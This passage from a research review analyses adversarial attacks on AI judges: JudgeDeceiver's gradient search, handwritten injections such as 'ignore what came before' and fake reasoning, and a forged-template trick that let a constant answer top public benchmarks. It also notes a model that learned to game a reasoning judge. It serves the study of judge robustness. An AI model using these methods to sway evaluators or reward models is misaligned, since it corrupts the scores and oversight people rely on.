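GCG differs from *AutoPrompt* mainly in the third step, where it tries swaps at all places in the same iteration. *AutoPrompt* chooses one place in advance and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make the small model Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful string, using the same number of copies per iteration. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and *AutoPrompt* for 25%.

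Zou and colleagues used 20 tokens, K = 256 and B = 512, so the shortlists contain 5,120 swaps and each iteration tests at most a tenth of them. Researchers still use these values. For example, *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) ran 100 such iterations per case to find suffixes that make a model give the answer planted in a passage.

It is uncertain how much the gradient contributes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* suggests that, in attacks on agents, local gradients may be less useful than broad random exploration. If the same holds for judges, an attacker without the judge's weights could run a similar search using only its output probabilities.

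### One iteration with invented numbers

In this example, the vocabulary has five tokens (lamp, moss, kettle, north and seven), and the injected sequence has two, currently "lamp lamp". There is one shadow response, so the target is either first, as answer (a), or second, as answer (b). The parameters are α = 1, β = 0.1, K = 2 and B = 3.

The attacker starts with the loss of the present sequence. When the target comes first, suppose the judge gives the letter a a probability of 5%, and the other words of the verdict a joint probability of 90%. Suppose also that the average surprise of the sequence is 6. Then

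- L_aligned = −ln(0.05 × 0.90) = 3.10
- L_enhancement = −ln(0.05) = 3.00
- L_total = 3.10 + 1 × 3.00 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.70

When the target comes second, the letter b has a probability of 20%, and the same calculation gives 3.92. The loss over both orders is 10.62.

Next, the attacker computes the gradient of that combined loss and estimates what each swap would do.

| New token | Estimated change if it replaces the first "lamp" | Estimated change if it replaces the second "lamp" |
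| --- | --- | --- |
| moss | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| kettle | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| north | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| seven | +0.5 | −1.1 |

With K = 2, the shortlist is north and moss for the first token, and kettle and seven for the second. Suppose the random draw picks every swap except seven. The attacker then runs the judge on each of the three new sequences, in both orders, and computes the true loss.

| Sequence | Probability of a, target first | Probability of b, target second | Average surprise | Loss over both orders |
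| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lamp lamp (present) | 5% | 20% | 6.0 | 10.62 |
| north lamp | 3% | 60% | 7.0 | 9.65 |
| moss lamp | 15% | 30% | 5.5 | 7.51 |
| lamp kettle | 8% | 22% | 8.0 | 9.89 |

The search keeps "moss lamp" because moss gave the largest true fall in the loss, even though its estimated fall was the smallest of the three. Kettle had ranked first by gradient, with an estimated fall of 2.6, but its true fall was only 0.73. The attacker corrects such errors by testing copies in full, provided that a good swap is shortlisted and then drawn.

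With "north lamp", the judge chooses the target 60% of the time when the target comes second. But when the target comes first, the target's chance of being chosen falls from 5% to 3%. The phrase seems to make the judge favour the letter b, whichever answer has that label. An attacker who had tested it only with the target in second place would have kept it.

The judge still selects the shadow response in both orders, so the attack continues from "moss lamp" with a new gradient. The search would have moved to the best of the three new sequences even if all three had been worse than "lamp lamp", because it does not require an improvement at every iteration.

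### Covering every position, then every practice set

Shi and colleagues call the sum over orders positional adaptation. For a practice set with m candidates, the loss is

L_set = L_total(target in position 1) + … + L_total(target in position m)

and each term has its own verdict, since the judge has to write (a) when the target comes first and (c) when it comes third. No sequence can make all of these likely by pushing one letter. It has to make the judge name whichever label belongs to the answer that contains the sequence.

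The attacker adds the practice sets to the search one at a time, so the loss covers only one set at first. After each iteration, the attacker checks whether the target wins from every position in every set in use, and adds the next set if it does. The search ends when the target has won all M sets or the iterations run out. In the March 2024 version, the check covered only the newest set, so the search could move on even if the target had started losing in an earlier one.

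Zou and colleagues had found that adding training prompts gradually worked better than optimising on all of them from the start. Shi and colleagues say the gradual approach also saves time. A likely reason is that few swaps improve an unoptimised sequence in every comparison, whereas a sequence that already wins in one set may need only small changes to win in the next.

The search stops once the target wins the last set, even narrowly, so D may be only slightly larger than the biggest lead among the shadow responses. A stronger real rival could then beat the target. If the iterations run out early, the later sets never influence the sequence.

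By default, the injected sequence is 20 tokens long, follows the target response and is initialized as the word "correct" repeated 20 times. Shi and colleagues ran 600 iterations with three shadow responses for each question, up from two in the March 2024 version. Most of the computing time goes into testing the copies. If each iteration tests 512 copies, as in Zou and colleagues' experiments, and places the target in turn at each of four positions among three shadow responses, one practice set needs 2,048 runs of the judge per iteration, or about 1.2 million over 600 iterations. Each further practice set adds to the total. The runs are short because the attacker already knows the verdict sentence and only has to compute its probability.

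### Why a search on one fixed prompt does not generalise

When an attacker targets a judge, the other candidate answers change between the search and the attack, and the letter that selects the target answer changes with its position. An ordinary jailbreak avoids both problems. The attacker writes the whole user message, so the prompt used in the search is nearly the same as the one used in the attack. The attacker also knows the wanted output in advance, because it is an opening phrase of agreement wherever the text appears.

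Shi and colleagues also ran GCG as it is used for jailbreaking, on one question and answer in one fixed position. On Mistral-7B with MT-Bench questions, the judge chose the target in 38% of trials, averaged over both orders, but chose it in both orders for only 8.6% of pairs. The formula that links ASR and PAC implies that the target won in exactly one order for about 59% of pairs. One would expect this result if many of the sequences, like "north lamp", steered the judge toward a particular letter or position in the prompt.

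JudgeDeceiver chooses its tokens by the same method as GCG, the attack by Zou and colleagues, so the problem lies in what GCG's search optimised. GCG has a universal version that adds up the loss over several harmful requests, and *LongPIBench* tests GCG both on single contexts and in a universal form. JudgeDeceiver applies the universal approach to judges, and also sums the loss over positions and adds the two extra losses.

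Running the search for longer does not make up for a lack of variety. When Zou and colleagues tested their suffixes on models not used in the search, success rose during the first half of a 500-step run and then began to fall, even though the loss on the training models did not get worse. They took this as a sign of overfitting. They were testing new models rather than new competing responses, but a sequence could overfit to its shadow responses in the same way.

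JudgeDeceiver also covers only some of the possible candidate orders. Moving the target through every position in a five-candidate set gives five prompts, but the other four answers could appear in 24 different orders each time, so covering every order would take 120 prompts. With 100 candidates, even the sum over the target's positions takes a lot of computation, at 51,200 runs per iteration for 512 copies.

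Wang, Jia and Gong (2025), in *ObliInjection*, argue that JudgeDeceiver, which Gong also helped to develop, does not account for this uncertainty about order. They used JudgeDeceiver to try to make Llama-4-17B reply with a fixed insult about a product when asked to summarise 100 reviews, only one of which the attacker had written, and it succeeded in 0.2% of cases. This task is quite different from judging, because the wanted reply is the same in every order and contains no index token. The result is therefore weak evidence about how JudgeDeceiver would perform when a model chooses among 100 answers, and even weaker evidence about choosing among five.

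Wang and colleagues' own attack minimises the average loss over random orders of the shadow texts. The attacker can test only a sample of the orders, so the estimate is noisy, and a poor sequence can look best in one iteration by luck. To reduce this risk, the attack adds up each sequence's results over several iterations and keeps a pool of good sequences, whereas GCG keeps only one. The attacker also doesn't need the operator's exact instruction, because a language model writes a substitute based on the general nature of the task. The attack therefore doesn't assume, as JudgeDeceiver does, that the judge's template is public.

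## Experiments with access to the judge's weights

For JudgeDeceiver's main experiment, Shi and colleagues took ten questions from MT-Bench and ten from LLMBar, a dataset for testing whether judges can tell which answer follows an instruction. They gave each question one bad target response and 50 good answers, picked by hand from 100 written by ten models. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B, so these answers were probably more varied than the shadow responses.

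The target responses were so poor that they were very unlikely to win on merit. One listed Dracula, Santa Claus and Sherlock Holmes as three public figures who support renewable energy. Another credited Sigmund Freud with discovering the central dogma of molecular biology.

The judges were Mistral-7B, Openchat-3.5, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, open models from 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters. Each judge chose between the target and one good answer at a time, in both orders, for 100 comparisons per question. ASR here is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the target, and the last two columns can be calculated from the ASR and the PAC.

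| Judge | Questions | Baseline | ASR | PAC | Pairs won in one order only | Pairs lost in both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 10.8% | 90.8% | 83.4% | 14.8% | 1.8% |
| Openchat-3.5 | MT-Bench | 0.5% | 89.2% | 79% | 20.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | MT-Bench | 31% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench | 3.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | LLMBar | 14.3% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% |
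| Openchat-3.5 | LLMBar | 1% | 88% | 81% | unclear | unclear |
| Llama-2-7B | LLMBar | 34.1% | 98.1% | 96.2% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | LLMBar | 2% | 97% | 94.4% | 5.2% | 0.4% |

The two unclear entries come from an error in the paper, which reports a PAC of 86% and an ASR of 77% for Openchat-3.5 on one LLMBar question. These figures are inconsistent because a target that wins 86% of pairs in both orders must win at least 86% of comparisons. Correcting either number would change that row's averages by at most about three points.

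The attack clearly worked on all four judges, while the handwritten injections in the same paper never achieved an ASR above 40.7%. But the 1,000 comparisons behind each row are weaker evidence than 1,000 independent tests would be, because all 100 comparisons on a question use the same injected sequence. Each row therefore depends on only ten searches, and their success varied widely. On Mistral-7B, the ASR for individual MT-Bench questions ranged from 71% to 99%.

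Llama-2-7B had the highest ASR but was also the worst judge. Without an attack, it picked the good answer in only 69% of comparisons on MT-Bench and 65.9% on LLMBar. The attack raised the ASR over the baseline most for Llama-3-8B (94 points on MT-Bench and 95 on LLMBar) and least for Llama-2-7B (68 and 64), although Llama-2-7B's baseline of 31% on MT-Bench left at most 69 points to gain. The PAC is more informative here, because the sequences also overcame Llama-2-7B's position bias. On the five MT-Bench questions where it had chosen almost purely by position, the attacked target won in both orders in 86% to 100% of pairs.

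### Pairs that the target wins in only one order

There are 80 combinations of judge and question, and in 70 of them

ASR = (100% + PAC) ÷ 2

This equation holds only if the target never lost a pair in both orders. In 18 of the 70 combinations, the target won every comparison. In the other 52, every loss turned into a win when the two answers changed places.

A strong sequence that loses only once in 100 comparisons cannot lose both halves of a pair, so the weaker sequences are more informative. On the second MT-Bench question, Openchat-3.5 rejected the target 22 times, each time in a different pair. If those losses had fallen at random among the 100 comparisons, about two pairs would have contained two losses.

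Under the simple model above, the sequence's shift D was nearly always large enough to win from the better position but sometimes too small to win from the worse one. Alternatively, some sequences may partly steer the judge toward one letter, whichever answer has it. That would also produce pairs that split, and the ASR and PAC alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Either way, the pattern affects how much an operator gains from swapping the positions of the two responses. Under the cautious rule that Zheng and colleagues proposed, a pair counts as a tie if the judge's verdict changes after the swap. The lowest PAC among the 80 sequences was 48%, again on Openchat-3.5. Under this rule, that sequence would have won 48% of its pairs, tied 46% and lost 6%. Even a tie with a good answer would be a success for its target response, which claimed that Hitler had planned to turn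 Russia into a theme park with bratwurst stands.

### Which parts of the search matter

Shi and colleagues tested the parts of the method mostly on one case, a request for headlines about renewable bio-energy, with Mistral-7B as the judge. If they again used 50 good answers, each percentage point of attack success rate corresponds to a single comparison.

| Change to the method | ASR | PAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
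| None | 97% | 94% |
| No loss on the whole verdict sentence | 87% | 78% |
| No extra loss on the index token | 84% | 72% |
| No perplexity loss | 98% | 96% |
| Search starts from 20 exclamation marks | 70% | 40% |
| Search starts from a handwritten sentence | 81% | 62% |
| Sequence placed before the answer | 94% | 90% |
| Sequence placed on both sides | 95% | 90% |

Removing either of the two losses that steer the judge toward the verdict weakened the attack somewhat, but it still worked in most comparisons, probably because the two losses overlap. Placement made little difference.

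The starting text mattered most. Starting from exclamation marks instead of the repeated word "correct" cut the PAC from 94% to 40%, a bigger drop than from removing any of the losses. The search that started from a handwritten sentence had the lowest initial loss and converged fastest, but it ended with a worse result. Shi and colleagues think it got stuck in a local optimum, where no single swap helps even though a better sequence exists.

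The results for α, the weight on the extra index-token loss, are harder to explain. The ASR was 84% with α at 0, at least 96% with α from 0.1 to 5, and 82% with α at 10. But the verdict sentence already gives the index token a weight of 1, so setting α to 0.1 raises its weight by only a tenth, which seems too small a change to raise the ASR by at least 12 points. The search draws its swaps at random, so if each number comes from a single search, some of these differences may be luck.

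Raising β, the weight on perplexity, weakened the attack, and the ASR fell to 71% at a β of 0.7. It improved fluency only up to a β of about 0.5, beyond which the perplexity of the attacked responses rose again. Shi and colleagues suggest that a heavily constrained sequence is less related to the answer it follows, which makes the whole response look stranger.

The paper prints one sequence found with the perplexity loss and one found without it. The one found without it is a jumble of symbols, fragments of program code and a few words of praise. The one found with it consists mostly of ordinary words in an order that makes little sense, though it seems to be about choosing something. A person reading a response containing either sequence would probably notice something was wrong.

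Adding a fifth candidate lowered the attack success rate (ASR). Tuning the attack on larger sets of candidates prevented this drop but took more computing time and graphics memory. An attacker who doesn't know how many rival candidates there will be therefore needs enough time and memory to tune for the largest plausible number.

### Comparison with jailbreak optimisers

Shi and colleagues also adapted four automatic jailbreak methods to the task and ran them against Mistral-7B. PAIR has a second language model write an injection and repeatedly revise it based on the results. TAP does the same along several branches and prunes the bad ones. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to produce new texts from the most successful earlier ones. GCG is the gradient search that JudgeDeceiver builds on.

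| Method | MT-Bench ASR | MT-Bench PAC | LLMBar ASR | LLMBar PAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No injection | 10.8% | not reported | 14.3% | not reported |
| PAIR | 12.1% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0% |
| TAP | 19.8% | 0% | 6.1% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 53.6% | 25.8% | 39.7% | 10.4% |
| GCG | 38% | 8.6% | 49.9% | 24.8% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 90.8% | 83.4% | 93.2% | 86.6% |

On LLMBar, PAIR and TAP did worse than no injection. The judge chose the bad answers in 14.3% of comparisons when nothing was added and in 1.1% when PAIR's injections were added. Both methods produce readable text of 115 to 163 tokens on average, and Mistral-7B may have treated such text as a flaw in the answer. The model that writes the injections may also have contributed to the poor results. In tests of TAP on agents, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that the attacking model sometimes refused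 to help and sometimes wrote injections that warned the target model not to trust them.

Like GCG, the other three jailbreak methods optimised for one prompt with the target in one fixed position, which put them at a disadvantage. The starting text may also explain part of the gap. GCG usually starts from a row of exclamation marks, and JudgeDeceiver performed worse when it started from the same text. Even then, JudgeDeceiver's PAC was 40% on the one question tested, against GCG's average of 8.6%.

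A later comparison by Li, Xu and colleagues produced nearly the opposite ranking. They ran 15 attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN but not JudgeDeceiver, against four judges on machine translation. A combination of handwritten tricks did best. The gradient-based attacks transferred poorly between models, and on all four judges they lowered the average score after correction for changes in the answer's quality. The researchers point out that every search had a fixed budget, so a longer one might have done better.

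The two papers are compatible because JudgeDeceiver tunes a sequence on the model that will judge it, whereas some of the sequences in the later comparison came from a different model. An attacker who can't tune a sequence on the real judge may well do better with a handwritten injection.

### Attacking the verdict and the explanation separately

Many judges explain their choice, which gives an attacker a second thing to aim at. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, compared two attacks that use GCG to find a suffix for answer b. The Comparative Undermining Attack aims only at the verdict and maximises

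P(B | x, a, b ⊕ δ) − P(A | x, a, b ⊕ δ)

where x is the question, a and b are the two answers, and A and B are the verdicts that name them. The Justification Manipulation Attack also aims at the explanation j:

Σ P(t appears in j), over words of praise − Σ P(t appears in j), over words of criticism + P(B)

Words of praise include "coherent" and "accurate", and words of criticism include "incorrect" and "irrelevant". An explanation full of praise for the target is meant to make the verdict look justified.

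The judges were Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B, two small open models, and the answers came from MT-Bench comparisons in which people had chosen a winner. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of attempts that changed the verdict to the target.

| Text added to the target | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random text of the same length | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Successful suffixes with their tokens shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
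| Handwritten instruction | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Justification Manipulation Attack | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver, as run by Maloyan and colleagues | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Comparative Undermining Attack | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The two controls at the top show that extra text alone rarely changes a verdict, and that the tokens of a successful suffix lose most of their effect when their order changes. So the search found particular sequences of tokens, not just a set of flattering words.

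The study's results on explanations are less clear. Targeting the explanation as well as the verdict halved the success rate, which Maloyan and colleagues attribute to the more complex objective. That is plausible, since the search has a limited number of tokens and must use some of them on words that don't decide the outcome. But the ASR counts only verdicts, so it doesn't measure whether the explanations became more favourable, which was the point of the attack. An attacker worried that a human will read the explanation might accept a lower success rate in return for a convincing one.

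The Comparative Undermining Attack also solves an easier problem than JudgeDeceiver. Its formula contains the rival answer a, so the attacker tunes the suffix against the real competitor, which an ordinary author never sees. Maloyan and colleagues also did not test the answers in the other order. When a prompt has two possible verdicts, raising P(B) − P(A) is almost the same as raising the probability of the letter B, so a suffix that makes the judge output B whatever the answers are, like "north lamp" in the invented example above, would count as a success.

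An ASR of about 31% under these conditions is much lower than the 88% to 98.9% in JudgeDeceiver's own experiments. The competing responses may explain some of the gap, but they can't explain all of it, because the target responses in Shi and colleagues' experiments were far worse than a losing answer from MT-Bench. A shorter search could be the reason, but the paper mentions a fixed number of iterations without giving the number.

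The 22.8% that Maloyan and colleagues report for JudgeDeceiver is not a failed replication, because they may have tested a different method under that name. They describe JudgeDeceiver as a set of universal templates that needs neither the judge's parameters nor a separate search for each case, but the published method needs both.

### Transfer to other questions and models

If a sequence works on only one question and one model, an attacker has to make a new one for each other question or model. Shi and colleagues tried each of their sequences on the other nine questions in the same dataset, with Mistral-7B and Openchat-3.5 as judges. The sequences usually did best on the question they were made for, but some also worked on others. One tuned on the ninth question won every comparison on the fifth. Sequences found on Mistral-7B carried over to other questions more often than those found on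 Openchat-3.5.

Transfer between models matters more for an attacker without the judge's weights. Shi and colleagues tuned sequences on Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B and then used them on 11 other models. They report only the ASR, without a baseline or the PAC, but the ASR sets a lower limit on the PAC. If the target wins a share ASR of all comparisons, it must win both orders in at least 2 × ASR − 100% of pairs. The last column gives that limit for sequences tuned on Llama-3-8B.

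| Judge | ASR, tuned on Llama-2-7B | ASR, tuned on Llama-3-8B | Lowest possible PAC, tuned on Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 75% | 81% | 62% |
| Llama-2-13B | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-70B | 56% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-3-70B | 51% | 88% | 76% |
| Mistral Large | 16% | 91% | 82% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44% | 51% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% | 88% | 76% |
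| Claude 3 Opus | 39% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 70% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 79% | 58% |

When GPT-4 (a version from January 2024) was the judge, the sequences from Llama-3-8B won in both orders in at least 58% of pairs. Position bias cannot produce that result, and GPT-4 would have been very unlikely to prefer such bad answers without the sequences. The 51% for Claude 3 Haiku is much weaker evidence, because position bias alone could produce nearly all of it.

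On GPT-4, sequences from Llama-2-7B succeeded in 5% of comparisons and those from Llama-3-8B in 79%. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B's larger and better training data made its sequences more general. They started these searches from a mixture of single words and sentence fragments, because they had found that such sequences transfer better. A simpler explanation may therefore be that some readable text survived the search, since readable praise could influence any judge. Testing the unoptimised starting text on GPT-4 would show how much the search contributed.

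Two source models are also too few to show what makes a good source. An attacker who can't test on the real judge would not know whether to expect 5% or 79%.

### Later searches and judges that reason

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) later attacked larger judges on an easier task, in which the judge answers yes or no when asked whether a solution is correct. Their search method needs no gradient. It builds short strings from the judge model's most probable next tokens, then keeps those that turn a "no" into a "yes". The resulting text has a perplexity of 1 to 100, compared with a million or more for typical gradient-based attacks, so a perplexity filter would have trouble detecting it.

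They tried these strings on six general-purpose models, the largest being Llama-3.3-70B, with four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of the rejected cases flipped to "yes". That rate is high because the string replaced the whole answer, and because a case counted as flipped if any string worked from a pool that could contain several hundred or more. The median single string flipped 30.3% of cases. When Li, Wu and Liu kept a wrong solution and added the strings to it, as an injection would, the average success rate was 27.5% on Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges.

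The transfer results are a little more worrying because strings found on a Llama model with three billion parameters also worked on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that gives scores from 1 to 5. It gave at least a 4 in 80.9% of cases with the strings and 37.7% without them. But both models belong to the Llama family, and the test had no rival answers, so it provides little evidence about choosing among candidates from different authors.

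These judges decide with their first token. Reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, are a harder target for a gradient search. If r is the reasoning, the probability that the judge names the target is

P(t | x, δ) = Σᵣ P(r | x, δ) × P(t | x, δ, r)

where the sum runs over everything the judge might write before its verdict. JudgeDeceiver gets the probability of a verdict from one forward pass, because the verdict comes straight after the prompt. With a reasoning judge, the attacker would have to generate the reasoning again for every copy of the sequence, and preferably several times, since one sample is a noisy estimate. A thousand tokens of reasoning take about a thousand forward passes to write, and JudgeDeceiver may already need over a million runs for one practice set.

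An attacker could probably get around this, for example by writing a short piece of reasoning that favours the target and searching for a sequence that makes the judge begin with it, much as GCG searches for an opening phrase of agreement. The Justification Manipulation Attack is a step in that direction. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two of the reasoning models that Li, Xu and colleagues used as judges, have downloadable weights, so someone could try this on them. But none of the experiments described here ran a gradient search against a reasoning judge.

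The indirect evidence is mixed. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), researchers introduced various biases and found that judges that reasoned first were consistent about 91% of the time, compared with about 85% for judges that did not. Those tests did not include sequences tuned against the judge. Li, Xu and colleagues found no consistent advantage for reasoning models under attacks that were mostly simpler than JudgeDeceiver. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model trained on a reasoning judge's verdicts learned to redefine the user's request in its own favour, without access to the judge's weights.

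White-box experiments can show that a judge is vulnerable much more easily than they can show that it is robust. One successful search proves that a winning sequence exists for that judge, and JudgeDeceiver repeatedly found such sequences for open models of seven and eight billion parameters. A failed search might only mean that the attacker started from the wrong text or stopped too early, as the results with exclamation marks suggest. Even a perfect white-box method would have to rely on attacks transferring from other models to current frontier judges with private weights, and the proprietary models in Shi and colleagues' transfer test date from 2024 or earlier.

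## Experiments without access to the judge's weights

An attacker without the judge's weights can write an injection by hand, or send the judge many versions and keep the ones that work best. Most judges in the early experiments were small open models or GPT-4. Current frontier models respond very differently to at least the simplest attacks.

### Six kinds of handwritten injection

Shi and colleagues compared JudgeDeceiver with six kinds of handwritten injection, five from earlier work on prompt injection and a sixth they devised.

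- A plain request tells the judge to name the answer that contains it.
- Separator characters, such as line breaks, go in front of the request so that it looks like a new part of the prompt.
- An "ignore what came before" injection tells the judge to drop its earlier instructions, then makes the request.
- Fake completion imitates a message from the assistant reporting that the task is done, so that the request looks like the next task.
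- A combination uses all of these devices at once.
- Fake reasoning makes no request. It imitates a judge's own reasoning, with a sentence about how well the answer meets the instruction.

The sandwich template works against the first five because it repeats the operator's request after the last candidate. Fake reasoning doesn't conflict with that request. It gives the judge a false reason to choose the target, so it is a borderline case between an injection and false evidence.

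The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the target on MT-Bench questions, averaged over both orders.

| Text added to the target | Mistral-7B | Openchat-3.5 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.8% | 0.5% | 31% | 3.6% |
| Plain request | 7.3% | 0.7% | 23.5% | 4.5% |
| Separator characters | 12.8% | 0.8% | 26.8% | 5% |
| "Ignore what came before" | 7.8% | 0.6% | 25% | 5% |
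| Fake completion | 7.7% | 0.9% | 24.5% | 5% |
| Combination | 12.8% | 1.8% | 28.3% | 4.9% |
| Fake reasoning | 16.3% | 9.6% | 40.2% | 13.4% |

None of the first five attacks raised the rate by more than two points over the baseline, and on Llama-2-7B all five lowered it. They won in both orders in at most 1% of pairs.

Fake reasoning raised the rate on every judge by 5 to 10 points. It worked best on LLMBar questions with Llama-3-8B, where the target won 24.1% of comparisons, up from 2% without an injection, and won 19% of pairs in both orders.

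Two features of the experiment may make handwritten requests look weaker than they are. First, the targets were absurd answers, so an injection had to overcome a very large difference in quality. Second, the attacker doesn't know which letter the target will get, so the request asked for the letter of whichever answer contained the request. A small model could try to follow it and still fail by misidentifying that answer.

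### Searching with the judge's replies

In a search without gradients, the attacker changes the injected text, sends it to the judge and keeps the change if the result improves. How well this works depends on what the judge returns. Suppose a change raises the target response's chance of being chosen from 1% to 5%. If the judge always outputs the most probable letter and the attacker sees only that verdict, the target loses both times and the attacker can't tell that the change helped. Scores from 1 to 10 would provide more information than a verdict, and probabilities would show the improvement.

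Li and colleagues tested PAIR and TAP, the rewriting methods that did poorly in Shi and colleagues' experiments, and AdvEval, a similar method that rewrites the response using the judge's feedback. These three did best among the automatic attacks they tried, but in pairwise judging they transferred to other judges less reliably than a handwritten combination.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler method called random search. The attacker starts with a short string, changes some of its tokens at random and asks the judge to compare answers to several questions. For each question, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the judge chooses the attacker's answer. The attacker keeps the change if the total loss falls. Like JudgeDeceiver, the search covers different positions for the attacker's answer, but it has no gradient to shortlist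 promising tokens.

The attack's longest search against GPT-4 took 384 steps with 10 questions. If each step tests one new string in one order, this would be 3,840 calls to the judge. JudgeDeceiver may need over a million runs for one question, although it starts from a much less favourable text.

### A constant answer that beats real models

Zheng and colleagues used this search to cheat on three public benchmarks. Their "null model" is a few lines of code that return the same text for every question. It can't win on merit, so nearly any win must come from the text's effect on the judge. They also assumed that the benchmarks' questions were secret and ran the search on questions from a public dataset. Their attacker therefore knows even less than JudgeDeceiver's, who has the question, though both know the judge's template.

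The judge was a GPT-4 model from November 2023. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it compared the null model's output with GPT-4's own answers to 805 instructions. Zheng and colleagues first tried readable messages that praised the response or told the judge to choose it. These won less than 1% of comparisons.

They then wrote a text that imitates the judge's template. AlpacaEval lists the two answers as separately labelled entries in a data structure. The null model's text appears to close its own entry, then adds an instruction to disregard the outputs above, a new instruction to output nothing, and two empty entries. A judge that treats this as the real comparison has to choose between two identical answers. GPT-4 tended to favour the first one, so the fake comparison lists the attacker's label first. When the null model comes first in the real prompt, the same text works by overwriting the other model's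 entry instead.

This handwritten text, adapted to each benchmark's template, won most comparisons, and adding a prefix found by random search raised its win rate further. The last column gives the best result each benchmark had verified for a real model before October 2024.

| Benchmark | Forged template | With random search | Best verified model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
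| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length-controlled rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers. The null model's output is short, so the correction added 17 points to the result for the forged template alone. The raw rate better measures how often the attack fooled the judge, and it was still higher than any verified model's.

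On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores each answer separately, and the null model averaged 9.55 out of 10. A pointwise attack can't score above 10, but that limit didn't protect the benchmark because real models averaged well below 10.

The forged template failed on other judges, winning 1.4% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B as the judge and 0.2% with Llama-3-70B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models follow instructions less well than GPT-4 and are therefore harder to mislead with a readable forgery. However, a longer random search of 8,192 steps raised the rates to 86.3% and 91.6%. By contrast, the same two judges preferred GPT-3.5's real answers to GPT-4's in 38.8% and 19.7% of comparisons.

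An optimised suffix had little effect on GPT-4 without the forged template, so the handwritten text seems to have given the search a useful starting point, as the word "correct" did for JudgeDeceiver.

The attacker also did not need the exact wording of the template. Zheng and colleagues ran the search on four reworded versions and then tested the result on the official one, with Llama-3-8B as the judge. The null model won 80.2% of comparisons, six points fewer than when the search had used the official template. So an operator would gain little by keeping the exact wording secret while publishing something close to it.

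The people running a leaderboard would soon notice a model that gave the same strange answer 805 times. But the attack text also works when added to ordinary answers. In tests on open judges, GPT-3.5 answers with the attack text added had win rates above 90%.

### What a success rate of 73.8% includes

In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) used five judges to compare three handwritten injections with ones found by a search. The first injection was a plain command to ignore the instructions and give a top score. The second, based on a winning entry in a Kaggle contest, put a long list of rare words before the command. The third, called contextual misdirection, started with relevant text, then broke off to give the command. The search used the judge's replies to guide a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most successful texts.

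The attacks covered four tasks, with 50 items each. An attack succeeded if it moved the judge's score by at least two points or, in a comparison, changed the verdict.

| Judge | Plain command | Rare words first | Contextual misdirection | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
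| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |

Rare words did worse than the plain command on every judge, so whatever helped the winning entry in the contest did not help here. The search did best on four of the five judges, but there it beat contextual misdirection by only four to six points.

The highest success rate, 73.8% for Gemma-3-4B, overstates how often an author could win a comparison in this way. The search changed this judge's verdict in only 35.6% of cases, so many of the successes must have changed the score without changing the verdict. The search changed Gemma-3-27B's verdict in 53.7% of cases, which makes the larger model more vulnerable by that measure, although its overall success rate is slightly lower.

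The definition also requires only a change of at least two points, in either direction. If a judge recognised the injection and cut the answer's score from 6 to 2, the attack would count as a success even though it backfired.

The five figures in the last column above probably also include attacks that someone who only submits text could not carry out. Maloyan and Namiot tested some attacks in which the attacker only submits text and others in which the attacker can alter the judge's instructions. Across judges and tasks, the search succeeded in an average of 53.2% of the first kind and 68.5% of the second. The five figures average 58.6%, which lies between these two rates.

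Finally, the margins of error look too small. The paper gives ±4.9 points for the 73.8% figure, but 200 independent trials would give about ±6. The experiment is still good evidence that simple commands affected judges of this generation, including GPT-4, but it does not reliably estimate how often those commands made a bad answer win.

### Why two studies disagree about the same attack

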